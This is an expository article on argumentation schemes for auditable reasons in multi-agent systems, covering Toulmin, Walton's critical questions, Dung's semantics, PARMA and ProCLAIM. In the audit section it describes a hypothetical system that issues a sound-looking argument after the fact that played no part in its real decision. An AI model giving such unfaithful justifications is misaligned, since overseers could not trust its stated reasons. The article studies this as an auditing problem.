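# Auditable justifications in multi-agent AI systems using argumentation schemes

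## Argumentation schemes, critical questions and what an audit of reasons requires

An argumentation scheme is a named template for a common kind of argument. It lists the premises the argument needs and the conclusion they support. It comes with critical questions, one for each of the usual ways such an argument can fail. "Take the pills, the doctor said so" fits the scheme for argument from expert opinion. "There is smoke, so presumably there is a fire" fits the scheme for argument from effect to cause. Arguments like these support their conclusions provisionally but don't prove them. People have catalogued them since Aristotle's *Topics*, but computer scientists mostly use the versions of the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton. *In Memoriam Douglas N. Walton*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, counts 96 schemes in the compendium he published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno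 in 2008.

A multi-agent system consists of several programs that make their own decisions and exchange messages. Since about 2000, researchers have given such programs argumentation schemes so that the programs can settle disagreements and people can read the reasons afterwards. *Argumentation schemes in AI*, a review of the literature up to 2021, covers 111 studies of schemes across artificial intelligence. Fifty of them formalise schemes or build them into formal systems, and only six are empirical, so the theory is much more developed than the testing. In much of this work, researchers hope to produce auditable justifications, which are recorded reasons whose premises, rule of inference, challenges and answers a third party can inspect and test.

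### An order and the reason for it

Suppose one agent monitors the pressure in a water main and another operates the valves. The first orders the second to shut valve 4. The second asks why, and the first answers that the sensor reads 9.4 bar.

That answer may not be enough. The second agent could doubt the reading, or it could accept the reading and still not know why 9.4 bar is a reason to shut the valve. More sensor data can settle only the first of these doubts.

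The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin built a model of argument around this difference in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume of essays on Toulmin, present the parts of the model as replies to a challenger who keeps pressing. Toulmin's own example concerns a man called Harry:

- Claim: Harry is a British subject.
- Data, in reply to "What have you got to go on?": Harry was born in Bermuda.
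- Warrant, in reply to "How do you get there?": someone born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject.
- Backing, in reply to "Why do you think that?": the statutes that make it so.
- Qualifier: "presumably", since the warrant holds only in general.
- Rebuttal: the circumstances that would set the warrant aside, for instance that both of Harry's parents were aliens.

The agent at the water main has supplied a claim and data. The warrant would be something like "a reading above 9 bar normally means a blockage, and a blockage calls for shutting the valve". The backing would be whatever engineering tests support that rule.

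Toulmin treated the warrant as a licence to infer rather than as one more premise, and anyone checking an argument has a practical reason to do the same. A premise about the sensor is true or false of this sensor today, whereas a warrant covers every case of its kind, and its authority comes from different sources in different fields. The warrant in Toulmin's example about Harry rests on law. In another of his examples, Petersen is a Swede and so almost certainly not a Roman Catholic, and the warrant rests on statistics about Swedes.

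A warrant can also fail in two ways. In *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, a formal version of the model, Bex and Prakken distinguish a rule that lacks backing from a valid rule that does not apply to the case because of an exception. An exception raises a problem for one decision, while missing backing raises a problem for every decision that used the rule. The backing may itself need an argument with its own warrant, and so on. Toulmin accepted that no argument could start unless people let some warrants pass provisionally, so an audit has to stop somewhere and should state where.

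### Why warrants can fail

Warrants like these are defeasible, meaning they hold in the normal case but give way when new information arrives. Nobody can write every exception into the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that a full statement of a scientific law would be hopelessly cumbersome, and that some exceptions have not yet been met or imagined. The same applies to rules about valves.

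In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the American philosopher John Pollock describes two ways such arguments can be defeated. In his example, someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then reports that not all swans are white. His report is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. Simon, a reliable man, then warns that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the connection between Herbert's saying something and its being true. Simon makes no claim about swans, and Herbert could still be right by luck.

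The two kinds of objection call for different responses. If a flow meter shows water running normally below valve 4, that is a reason to think there is no blockage, and someone has to weigh the meter reading against the pressure sensor's. If technicians are recalibrating the pressure sensor, its reading no longer counts as evidence, so there is nothing to weigh, although the main may still be blocked. An auditor cannot tell which of these happened from a log entry that reads "objection raised, order withdrawn".

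Toulmin's term "rebuttal" does not clearly separate undercutting from rebutting. Bex and Prakken note that he describes a rebuttal as withdrawing the authority of the warrant, which is undercutting, but that in several of his examples it also seems to justify the opposite conclusion. They adopt the undercutting reading, and most computational work keeps Pollock's two terms.

### The scheme for expert opinion

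Herbert's report about the swans is an argument from expert opinion, the scheme that researchers most often use as their standard example. In the version that Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, takes from the 2008 compendium, it has two premises:

- Major premise: source E is an expert in a domain S, and proposition A falls within S.
- Minor premise: E asserts A.
- Conclusion: A is true.

A longer version adds the conditional "if E is an expert in S and asserts A, then A is true" as a separate line. This is what Toulmin calls the warrant, which the shorter version leaves implicit. Walton insists on reading the conditional as defeasible.

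The scheme has six critical questions. Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical questions in computational models of legal argument*, explain what each one challenges, and most of the last column below follows their account.

| Question | Wording | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | The major premise, on whether E has expert knowledge at all |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | The major premise, on whether E's domain is the relevant one |
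| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | The minor premise, since E may have said something else |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable as a source? | The step from premises to conclusion (an undercutter) |
| Consistency | Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | The conclusion, through rival testimony |
| Backup evidence | Is E's assertion based on evidence? | An unstated premise, that E had evidence |

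The consistency row is less settled than the table suggests. A second expert who asserts the opposite gives a reason to believe the opposite, which is rebuttal by Pollock's definition. Walton diagrams a clash between two experts this way, as an argument for A and an argument against it. But Carneades, the software he uses, stores disagreement among experts as an exception to the scheme, and an exception works as an undercutter.

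Walton holds that an argument defaults when someone asks a critical question. Once the question is adequately answered, the argument stands until the next one, and it grows stronger with each question it survives. He adds that some questions make an argument default merely by being asked, while others do so only if the asker supplies evidence. If a challenger asks about an expert's backup evidence, the proponent has to produce it, but a challenger who questions the expert's honesty has to offer some sign of dishonesty. Lawyers call this duty to supply evidence the burden of proof, and researchers have proposed competing ways to compute it.

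Fitting a real argument to the scheme takes judgement. Walton and Gordon use the example of a medical examiner who testifies that tissue from a crime scene matches a suspect's DNA. The examiner doesn't name the domain S. It could be medicine or forensic medicine, and the answer to the field question may well differ between the two.

Walton discusses a messier case at length: the Getty kouros, a statue that the J. Paul Getty Museum bought in 1985 as an ancient Greek work. Stanley Margolis, a geologist, found that the surface of the stone had lost magnesium through a process that he believed took many centuries, and concluded that no forger could have made the statue. In the 1990s Miriam Kastner, a marine chemist, produced the same effect in a laboratory. Walton describes her result in one place as casting doubt on a premise of Margolis's argument and in another as attacking its conclusion.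 Auditors should expect to disagree about how to classify some objections, since even the leading theorist of schemes classified this one in two ways.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that appeals to experts are weak arguments that do not deserve even provisional trust, citing evidence that experts do only slightly better than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi tested only the bare form "E says A, therefore A" and left out the other premises and the questions. Walton is right about the form, but his reply does not answer the evidence. If honest, well-qualified experts in some field still do little better than chance, an argument can pass all six questions and deserve no belief. The warrant then lacks backing in that field, but the six questions are mostly about the individual expert. A designer who gives agents this scheme therefore has to check separately that the experts in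 question have a decent record.

### Computing which arguments survive

Critical questions lead to counterarguments, which can themselves be countered. The usual method for working out which arguments to accept comes from Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung defines an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs recording which argument attacks which.

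Take three arguments from the water main:

- A: the sensor reads 9.4 bar, so shut valve 4.
- B: technicians are recalibrating that sensor, so its reading is no guide to the pressure.
- C: the maintenance log shows that the technicians finished before the reading, so the recalibration is no objection to it.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The framework is therefore AR = {A, B, C} with attacks = {(B, A), (C, B)}.

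An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S contains an attacker for each of its attackers. In plainer terms, S defends it. Dung writes F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F maps to itself, and in a finite framework anyone can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes:

1. F(∅) = {C}. The empty set defends only arguments that nothing attacks. C has no attacker, while A and B have one each.
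2. F({C}) = {A, C}. The only attacker of A is B, and C attacks B, so A comes in. B stays out, because nothing in the set attacks C.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing has changed, so this is the grounded extension.

The order to shut the valve stands because C defeats B, the argument against it, and so reinstates the order. Caminada (2008) illustrates the same pattern in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics* with Ralph, who fishes on Sundays. On Mother's Day he visits his parents instead, but in leap years they are away on holiday, so the argument that he goes fishing is reinstated.

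A fourth argument, D, could attack C on the grounds that somebody filled in the log entry before the work was finished. The calculation then gives F(∅) = {D} and F({D}) = {B, D}, where it stops, so A is out. Adding D, which is three attacks away from A, reverses the result without changing A or the reading it rests on.

The method accepts no arguments in some conflicts. In Pollock's example, Jones enters a windowless room and says it is raining. Smith, who is equally reliable, then enters and says it is not. Because the two reports attack each other, neither is unattacked, and the grounded extension is empty. Pollock advises withholding belief. An agent that orders a valve shut because of an argument in that position has gone beyond what its arguments support, and anyone who reads the framework can see this.

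Dung's framework has a major limitation, which he chose deliberately: it ignores the internal structure of arguments. Each argument is an abstract entity defined only by the attacks it makes and receives, so the calculation works the same way for good objections and silly ones. Someone still has to decide whether B really attacks A, and schemes with their critical questions are one way to do that. According to Atkinson and colleagues, this is roughly why the two lines of work joined up.

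### Explicit, implicit and learned warrants

The method above also assumes that someone can write down the arguments, including their warrants. How far this assumption holds depends on the kind of warrant.

An explicit warrant is a rule that someone has written down. Walton and Gordon print a data record for an argument from expert opinion that a defendant is mentally ill. Its fields hold the name of the scheme, the ordinary premises, the presumptions (the expert is credible and had evidence) and the exceptions (the expert is untrustworthy or disagrees with other experts). Anyone can therefore look up which rule licensed the conclusion.

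An implicit warrant is an unstated rule that an argument relies on. Logicians call an argument with a missing part an enthymeme. Dung's paper opens with an exchange between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that talks are impossible because the second's government does not recognise his. His argument relies on the unstated rule that whoever causes a state of affairs is responsible for it unless the action was justified. When the second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual, the first answers that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. This answer depends on the exception in the rule, so a listener who had assumed a rule without the exception would not see why it counts as a defence. Reconstructing an implicit warrant always carries this risk, because more than one rule will usually fill the same gap.

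A learned warrant is a regularity that a system acquired in training and that nobody wrote as a rule. A neural network trained on ten years of the waterworks' records may come to order valve 4 shut on some combination of pressure, season and time of day, and there may be no short sentence that captures the combination. The warrant about Petersen also came from data, but somebody stated it. Bex and Prakken can therefore set out the argument for it, in which a survey found that fewer than 2% of the Swedes investigated were Roman Catholic, and this supports the warrant unless the sample was biased. Every part of that argument can be challenged. The network has the data and the behaviour, but no stated warrant that connects them.

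### What an audit must establish

An audit of reasons has five things to find out:

1. Which rule took the agent from its data to its claim?
2. Is that rule stated in the record, or did someone reconstruct it afterwards?
3. Who may challenge the argument, and who must answer each challenge?
4. Does the record contain the challenges and the answers, including the challenges that nobody answered?
5. Did the stated reason produce the decision?

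People are not especially good at identifying an argument's scheme from text alone. According to *Argumentation schemes in AI*, annotators identified schemes with only fair consistency in some studies, and with satisfactory consistency where researchers reduced the schemes to a few categories or used expert annotators. If an agent stores the scheme's name when it builds the argument, the auditor doesn't have to identify it.

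The third item, the rule about who must answer a critical question, determines how an auditor should interpret an unanswered one. Suppose the log shows a question about the expert's honesty and no reply. The argument stands if the challenger had to bring evidence and brought none, but it fails if the proponent had to answer. The log is the same in both cases, so the rule must be recorded too. The fourth item matters because of arguments like D. If D were missing from the record, an auditor would compute the grounded extension correctly and still approve an order that should have lapsed.

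A good enough record can settle all of this, but the fifth item concerns what caused the decision, which the theory so far does not cover. Toulmin's model describes how someone defends a claim, and Hitchcock and Verheij point out that he was not concerned with how the person came to hold it.

Designers of agent languages went further and deliberately left agents' inner workings out of the definitions of messages. In KQML, an early language for messages between agents, an agent could tell another something only if it believed it and knew that the other wanted to know. Atkinson and colleagues explain that no outsider can verify such conditions. Designers instead defined messages by public commitments. An agent that asserts a proposition is committed to it for the length of the dialogue, whatever it believes. Outsiders can then check whether agents follow the rules of the exchange, but an agent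 can follow every rule while basing its decisions on something other than its stated commitments.

It is easy to build a system, even by accident, that gives good arguments for its decisions when those arguments played no part in them. Walton and Gordon compare schemes to cookie cutters, which scholars had mostly used to identify the shape of existing arguments and newer programs use to make new ones. But a program that can construct an argument for a given conclusion can also construct one for a conclusion it reached by other means. For example, the trained network might order valve 4 shut because it is three in the morning in January. A second module then searches the rule book for an argument that ends in "shut valve 4", finds the pressure rule, and prints it. The argument is good, because the sensor does read 9.4 bar, the rule has sound backing, and every critical question has an answer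 on file, but it had no part in the decision. The reverse can also happen, when an agent accurately reports that it followed a foolish rule.

Researchers call the match between stated and actual reasons faithfulness, and an auditor cannot check it by reading the argument alone. For a program that runs on explicit rules, an execution trace can show that the rule cited in the argument is the one that fired. For a trained model, the auditor has to experiment, for instance by changing the reading to 7 bar, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the order still goes out. This tests whether the reading affected the decision, but it does not show that the model followed the stated rule. Measuring faithfulness in language models has become a research problem of its own.

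To judge a single order, the waterworks seems to need only a sound argument for shutting the valve, whatever went on inside the agent. If the main is blocked, the valve should be shut. But engineers can't use that argument to predict later orders unless it reflects how the agent decides. Those who have read the justification will expect the agent to leave the valve open at 7 bar, and on a January night it will shut it.

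## Agents arguing over what to do: the PARMA protocol

An argument for an action, such as shutting valve 4, differs from an argument for a belief, such as that the water main is blocked, because someone can accept every premise and still reasonably refuse to act. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, proposed an argumentation scheme for actions, a set of critical questions for the scheme, and a protocol called PARMA, in which two parties argue over a proposal by exchanging fixed types of message.

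### Why the practical syllogism fails

Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to set out reasoning about action as a syllogism. Atkinson and colleagues take their example from the British philosopher Anthony Kenny:

- A traveller has to reach London by 4.15.
- The 2.30 train gets there in time.
- So the traveller will take that train.

Nobody can accept the premises of a valid deduction and deny its conclusion. Here the traveller can do so on any of three grounds:

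- There may be another way to reach London by 4.15.
- Catching the train rules out other things the traveller could do, and one of them may matter more than being in London.
- The journey may have other consequences, such as its cost, that are bad enough to make the traveller give up the goal.

The American philosopher John Searle considered a repair in which the traveller wants to be in London "all things considered" and the train is, all things considered, the best way to get there. He was not satisfied with it. Nobody can consider all things, and working out what is best is a large part of what practical reasoning is for.

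Many software agents avoid the difficulty because their designers have done the reasoning in advance. In the belief-desire-intention design, an agent has beliefs about the world, desires it could satisfy, and intentions it has committed to. It takes its plans from a library and usually chooses among them with a fixed utility function, which scores each outcome.

Atkinson and colleagues instead treat the argument as a presumption in favour of acting, which stands until someone raises an objection that nobody can answer. They start from one of Walton's schemes: G is a goal for an agent, doing A is sufficient to achieve G, so the agent ought to do A. Walton's four critical questions are whether there are other ways to achieve G, whether the agent has other goals, whether doing A has other consequences, and whether the agent can do A. The first three cover the objections to Kenny's syllogism.

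### Circumstances, goals and values

Walton's word "goal" can refer to several things. Suppose a man in Liverpool wants to say goodbye to a friend who is about to leave London for Australia indefinitely. He must reach London before 4.30, and the 1.30 train arrives at 4.15. He can justify catching it in three ways, and each leaves him different alternatives.

| His reason | What the reason names | An alternative to the train |
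|---|---|---|
| He wants to be in London before 4.30 | New circumstances | Drive to London |
| He wants to see his friend before the friend leaves London | A goal | Drive to Heathrow and say goodbye there |
| Friendship requires that he see his friend | A value | Telephone and apologise |

If the trains stop running, someone who knows only the first reason will look for a car, but someone who also knows that friendship is at stake can suggest a phone call.

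The full scheme keeps the three apart. Its conclusion is that we should perform action A, and it has four premises:

1. The current circumstances are R.
2. Performing A in R leads to new circumstances S, written apply(A, R, S).
3. Goal G is true in S, written S ⊨ G.
4. G promotes value V, written value(G) = ⟨V, +⟩.

In PARMA, a value is a social interest such as friendship, safety or equality. A goal is a state of affairs that either holds or does not, and a value explains why an agent wants it. Two agents can therefore pursue the same goal for different reasons.

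### Sixteen questions, then seventeen

Splitting up the goal expands Walton's four questions to sixteen. The examples on the right show how each group might apply to the man in Liverpool.

| Target | Critical questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances true? Are they possible? Is the action possible? | The friend left this morning |
| Effects of the action | Does the action have the stated consequences? Do they include the goal? Are the consequences possible? Is the goal achievable? | The 1.30 arrives at 5 o'clock |
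| Alternatives | Could something else bring about the same consequences, the same goal, or the same value? Does the action rule out another that would promote a different value? | He could telephone |
| Side effects | Does the action also demote the value it was meant to promote? Does it demote another value? Does it promote another? | He will miss his daughter's concert |
| Values | Does the goal promote the value? Is the value legitimate? | A rushed goodbye does nothing for the friendship |

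Atkinson and colleagues also suggest how the parties might settle each dispute. They can resolve a factual dispute, such as whether the train arrives on time, by investigating. Disputes over alternatives and side effects depend on preferences, so the parties must compare these or let someone with authority choose. Atkinson and colleagues think some of the remaining disputes concern language, and that the parties should settle them by agreeing on terms beforehand. They count disputes over whether a value is worth promoting among these, which seems wrong, because two people who disagree about whether national prestige is worth promoting can still understand each other.

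Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007) added the seventeenth question a year later, in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*. They modelled a situation as a set of states connected by joint actions, in which every agent acts at the same time. The result of one agent's action then depends on what the others do, so a critic can ask whether the others are sure to do their part.

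*States, goals and values*, a later revision of the scheme, gives an example of two trains on separate tracks that share a narrow tunnel. If both trains are waiting and both rank safety above progress, each has a good argument for staying put, and neither ever moves. But if the westbound train knows that the eastbound one counts entering the tunnel as progress only when entry is safe, the westbound train can answer the seventeenth question and go through.

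### The moves of the protocol

PARMA has 25 moves. Five control the dialogue, for instance by opening it or by accepting a denial. The other 20 let a participant state part of a proposal, ask about it, deny it, or deny that something in it, such as the action or the value, exists.

Each participant has a commitment store, a public list of the claims it must defend. The rules specify which commitments a move requires and which it creates. An argument over the 1.30 train would go like this:

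1. The proponent states the circumstances, the action, its consequences, the goal they include and the value it promotes, in that order. Each statement requires commitment to the earlier ones.
2. The opponent thinks the train arrives at 5 o'clock, so it denies the stated consequences and states different ones. It may do this because the proponent has committed to the original consequences.
3. If the proponent accepts the denial, it commits to the opposite of its earlier claim. If it rejects the denial, the protocol marks a disagreement.

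The protocol shows where the parties disagree, but they have to check a timetable or move to another kind of dialogue to resolve the disagreement. It also does not require evidence for a denial, so an obstinate opponent can deny everything the proponent says.

An auditor gets a precise record from this, but only of public commitments, which need not match what an agent believes or intends.

### How an agent finds its arguments

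For agents that argue without people, Atkinson and colleagues sketch an extension of the belief-desire-intention design. Each agent gets a function for every value it recognises, which takes a desire and returns a number from −1 to 1. A positive number means that satisfying the desire promotes the value. An agent can argue for an action if three conditions hold:

- Its beliefs are consistent with the action's preconditions.
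- Its beliefs allow that the action would achieve the goal.
- The goal satisfies a desire that promotes one of its values.

The first condition requires consistency rather than belief, so an agent can argue from an assumption and wait for someone to correct it. This happens at once in their example, in which three agents called Jay, Kay and El choose a treatment for a patient at risk of blood clots:

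1. Kay proposes doing nothing, which is cheap, on the assumption that the patient's platelets are not very sticky.
2. Jay knows that they are. It corrects Kay and proposes aspirin, for safety.
3. Kay knows that the patient has a history of gastritis. Assuming that no acid-reducing drug is available, it objects that aspirin would cause dangerous acidity.
4. Jay proposes another drug, clopidogrel. El prefers aspirin, and all three agents can object to the cost of clopidogrel.
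5. El reports that an acid-reducing drug is available. This defeats Kay's objection and reinstates the argument for aspirin.

Until the last step, the choice depended on whether safety mattered more than cost, but now aspirin is the better option under either ranking, given El's preference for it.

The surviving arguments become the agents' intentions. The agents have no other way of choosing, so the argument on record is also the one that produced the decision. This answers the last item on the audit list, but only for agents built this way.

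### When an attack fails

Dung's method for computing which arguments survive treats every attack as successful. That suits disputes about facts, but people arguing about what to do often accept that an objection is true and still favor the action, because they care more about something else. Bench-Capon's 2003 paper *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* added values to Dung's framework to allow for this.

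A value-based argumentation framework has five parts, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩. The first two are Dung's arguments and attacks. V is a set of values, val assigns each argument the value it promotes, and P is a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. An argument x defeats an argument y for an audience if x attacks y and the audience does not rank val(y) above val(x). To find what an audience should accept, one deletes the attacks that fail for that audience and applies Dung's method to the rest. This gives each audience a single, non-empty set of accepted arguments, provided that no loop of attacks runs entirely through arguments with the same value.

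Bench-Capon's main example comes from a debate between the legal theorists Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He is about to fall into a coma, so he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation.

- A (life): Hal was justified, because people may use others' property to save their lives.
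- B (property): it is wrong to infringe someone's property rights. B attacks A.
- C (property): if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. C attacks B.
- D (life): Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, so he has no duty to pay even if he can. D attacks C.

Two agents can accept these arguments and attacks and still reach different conclusions:

| | Life ranks above property | Property ranks above life |
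|---|---|---|
| B's attack on A | Fails | Succeeds |
| C's attack on B | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| D's attack on C | Succeeds | Fails |
| Surviving arguments | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| Was Hal justified? | Yes | Yes |
| Must he compensate Carla? | No | Yes |

Neither agent has made a mistake. The agent that puts life first also accepts B, so it agrees that infringing property rights is wrong, but it ranks saving a life higher. The agent that puts property first would have condemned Hal if compensation had not countered B.

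Both agents accept A, so someone can persuade either agent that Hal was justified without changing that agent's values. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if at least one does. If we ignore values, the attacks have the same pattern as in the valve 4 example, where adding D overturned A, but here A survives under both rankings.

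Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first, since anything else would be wishful thinking. If Carla had plenty of insulin, the objection that Hal endangered her life fails, however much an agent values life.

Because the ranking is explicit, outsiders can redo the calculation and catch errors. *Value-based Argumentation*, a later overview by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, gives the example of a government that wants fewer road deaths. Speed cameras and driver education would both save lives, but cameras would restrict freedom and education would cost money. If the government ranks budget first, then life, then freedom, it installs cameras. If it keeps budget first but ranks freedom above life, it does nothing.

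They add that ranking freedom first, then budget, then life would favour education. By their own rule it would not, because budget still ranks above life, so the objection to spending defeats the argument for education. To favour education, the government would have to rank life above budget.

A ranking is also crude because it ignores amounts. For an agent that ranks life first, no argument about property can defeat one about life, however large the loss of property or small the danger to life. The value functions of Jay, Kay and El return numbers, but the rules for building arguments use only each number's sign.

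Agents can also disagree about values without ranking them differently. In *States, goals and values*, Mary and Jane are each offered a better job abroad, away from their partners. They agree on the facts, hold the same values and may rank them the same way. But Jane thinks success would make her happier, while Mary thinks separation would make her less happy, so Jane takes the job and Mary stays. Earlier versions of the model recorded only that the move promoted happiness for one and demoted it for the other. The revision makes each agent state the rule behind that judgement, so the other can challenge a warrant that was previously implicit.

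### What people and agents have used

Atkinson and colleagues describe two programs for human users. The first, written in Java, let two people argue by choosing PARMA's moves. It blocked illegal moves, showed both players' commitment stores on screen, and saved the final stores and a history that included the illegal attempts. While building it, the researchers found that casual users would struggle, because choosing the right move required knowing the underlying theory. The program also relied on cooperation, since an uncooperative player could stall the discussion without breaking a rule.

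The second program, an online forum for political debate, hid the theory from its users. *PARMENIDES*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, presented it as a way for governments to justify proposals and ask citizens about the justification. The forum took users through the argument for a policy and let them disagree at selected points, each corresponding to a critical question. Officials could then see whether people doubted the facts, the policy's effects or the values behind it. In *Political Engagement Through Tools for Argumentation*, Cartwright and Atkinson extended the forum to several debates and added tools to analyse the replies.

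The 2006 paper describes the forum as an improvement on the Java program, but it doesn't report how many people used either program or how well they understood the arguments. The evidence is that the programs ran and their designers learned from them, which is much weaker than evidence from a user trial.

*An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion*, by Riley, Atkinson and colleagues, later described a system for software agents. It extends a formal system that handled three of the seventeen questions by adding the others that applied. The agents first pool their beliefs to establish the current situation, then argue over actions, and a value-based framework determines which actions are acceptable. If several remain, the agent that opened the dialogue chooses among them. All the agents cooperate and reveal what they believe, so the system doesn't show what would happen if one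 lied.

### Arguing over joint plans

The original scheme covers only the next state of the world, so an action whose benefit comes later is awkward to justify. Atkinson and Bench-Capon extended it to longer-term reasons, and *Arguments over Co-operative Plans*, by Medellin-Gasque, Atkinson and colleagues, extended it to plans that need several agents. In this version, an agent proposes a plan instead of a single action, and the plan can promote several values. The scheme has 66 critical questions in six layers, which run from single actions and their timing, through how actions combine, to the whole plan, its timing and its alternatives.

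In one example, an aid agency wants to reach a village in a conflict zone and needs a peacekeeping force to escort it on some roads. The agency proposes a route through zone G. The peacekeepers, who are the only ones with surveillance data, see fighting there and reject the plan because it would reduce the agency's security. They propose that the agency take another road while they deal with the fighting. The agency accepts the first step but objects that it cannot travel the last stretch alone. In the final plan, it waits until the peacekeepers can join it.

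The questions help here because each objection shows which part of the plan needs changing. But a recorded question can still get a poor answer. Early in the dialogue, the peacekeepers object that they are not in zone C, where the plan has them start. The agency replies that their position counts as zone C, and the peacekeepers accept this without evidence. An auditor who checked only that every question had an answer would miss the problem.

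Medellin-Gasque and colleagues wrote the dialogue by hand as an illustration. They left the protocol and a prototype for future work and analysed only two-action plans, in effect one action for each agent.

### What the designer still decides

Atkinson and colleagues criticise the usual belief-desire-intention agents because the designer fixes their options and preferences in advance. The same objection applies to the agents they propose. Someone has to supply the finite lists of actions, facts and values, and Jay, Kay and El share the same value functions. Aspirin increases the risk of bleeding, but none of the agents in the example mentions this because none has any belief about bleeding. One critical question concerns harmful side effects, but an agent can answer it only with the side effects it knows. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon's overview, designers still commonly choose a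 new set of values for each problem.

The scheme does reduce the designer's control in some ways. Agents with different knowledge can correct one another, as El did with the acid-reducing drug, and agents with different priorities can rank the same values differently. A successor to the PARMENIDES forum also let members of the public propose their own policies.

*States, goals and values* offers the more general defence that something must be taken as given, and that values are a better starting point than desires because they explain why an agent wants something. This fairly answers anyone who demands that agents justify everything. But it does not make the lists any longer, so the claim that this kind of reasoning is open-ended applies much more to people who can think of new options than to the agents.

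The objection is less damaging for an audit, because a pharmacist who reads the agents' list of side effects can see that bleeding is missing. If the agents had only given aspirin a utility score of 0.7, the pharmacist could not tell whether anyone had considered bleeding.

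## Agents arguing over donor organs: ProCLAIM

ProCLAIM is a model for deciding by argument whether a proposed action is safe. Researchers at the Technical University of Catalonia developed it between 2005 and 2012 with colleagues in Britain, including Atkinson and McBurney, and applied it mainly to organ transplants. PARMA shows two parties where they disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement. ProCLAIM adds a mediator, a software agent that tells the parties which objections they may raise, rejects irrelevant arguments and works out whether the proposal withstands the objections.

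### One coordinator's judgement

*Using Arguing Agents to increase the Human Organ Pool for Transplantation* (Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues, 2005) describes how Catalan hospitals handled donor organs at the time. A transplant coordinator at the donor's hospital judged which organs were viable, meaning fit to transplant. The Catalan transplant organisation, OCATT, offered the viable ones to one transplant unit after another, then to the rest of Spain, and then abroad. If the coordinator judged an organ non-viable, no other hospital heard of it. The coordinator could consult a unit that had a suitable patient, but normally did so only when the patient was in the coordinator's own hospital.

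Catalonia discarded 95% of the pancreases, 85% of the lungs, 60% of the hearts, 20% of the kidneys and 15 to 20% of the livers from donors whom hospitals had detected. The paper doesn't break these figures down by cause, so they don't show how many of the discarded organs another hospital would have wanted. It also concedes that a drastic improvement may be unrealistic.

The main argument for ProCLAIM is that an organ's viability depends on the patient as well as the organ. A liver from a donor with hepatitis C may be unacceptable for most patients but acceptable for one who already has the virus. Doctors also disagree about the criteria, which change quickly. A coordinator who doesn't know the patient or the criteria used at the patient's hospital can therefore discard an organ that doctors there had good reason to use.

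### Asking every hospital

The researchers built their proposal on CARREL, an earlier design for a network of agents that would match organs and tissues to patients across hospitals. Hospitals that join CARREL agree to make all their organ offers through it, accept its allocations and report what happens to each organ. The new procedure runs as follows:

1. The coordinator's agent enters an organ, with her reasons for judging it viable or non-viable.
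2. An agent for the transplant organisation checks the organ against local policy and looks for matching patients.
3. The mediator notifies every hospital that has a matching patient. Each transplant unit replies with reasons for accepting or refusing the organ for that patient.
4. If the unit and the coordinator agree, the mediator accepts their view. If they disagree, it tests the unit's arguments against the coordinator's, and the unit prevails if its arguments hold up.
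5. CARREL offers the organ to the units that have established its viability, one at a time.

A unit that argues for an organ commits itself to transplanting it. It can still withdraw, for instance if the patient develops a fever, but it has to justify doing so.

Theorists of dialogue would call this exchange a deliberation, in which the participants share a problem and try to decide what to do. In a persuasion dialogue, each party tries to win the other over to its own claim, and in a negotiation each tries to get a good deal. The type of dialogue affects what a party should disclose. Because the point here is to help the unit judge the organ, Tolchinsky and colleagues want the coordinator to include the weaknesses of her own case, which a debater would have no reason to do.

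The shared goal is partly an idealisation, since a unit with a dying patient has a motive to call a doubtful lung viable. ProCLAIM's deliberations are also narrower than most, because the participants only judge whether one proposed action is safe. Unlike the aid agency and the peacekeepers, they don't search for a better plan.

### The mediator's tasks and resources

Tolchinsky, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Agents Deliberating Over Action Proposals Using the ProCLAIM Model* (2007), give the mediator three tasks. It tells the participants which moves are legal at each stage, decides whether the arguments they submit are relevant to the domain, and evaluates the arguments it has admitted. It draws on four resources:

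| Resource | Contents in the transplant case | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Argument scheme repository | Schemes and their critical questions | Determines the legal moves |
| Guideline knowledge | Criteria that transplant organisations have agreed | Checks that an argument fits established medicine |
| Case-based reasoning engine | Past transplants and the arguments about them | Adjusts the strength of arguments and suggests new ones |
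| Argument source manager | The roles and reputations of the agents | Adjusts strength according to who is arguing |

The mediator discards any argument whose strength falls below a threshold. It then applies Dung's method to the rest and approves the action only if the argument proposing it is among the winners.

The 2007 paper simplifies the scheme for actions in two ways. It drops the values, because all the agents are supposed to promote the same one, the recipient's quality of life. Cost therefore plays no part. The paper also presumes that a transplant is appropriate once some minimum conditions hold, such as an available organ and a patient who needs it. Anyone who opposes the transplant must point to a specific harm, such as graft failure, cancer or severe infection.

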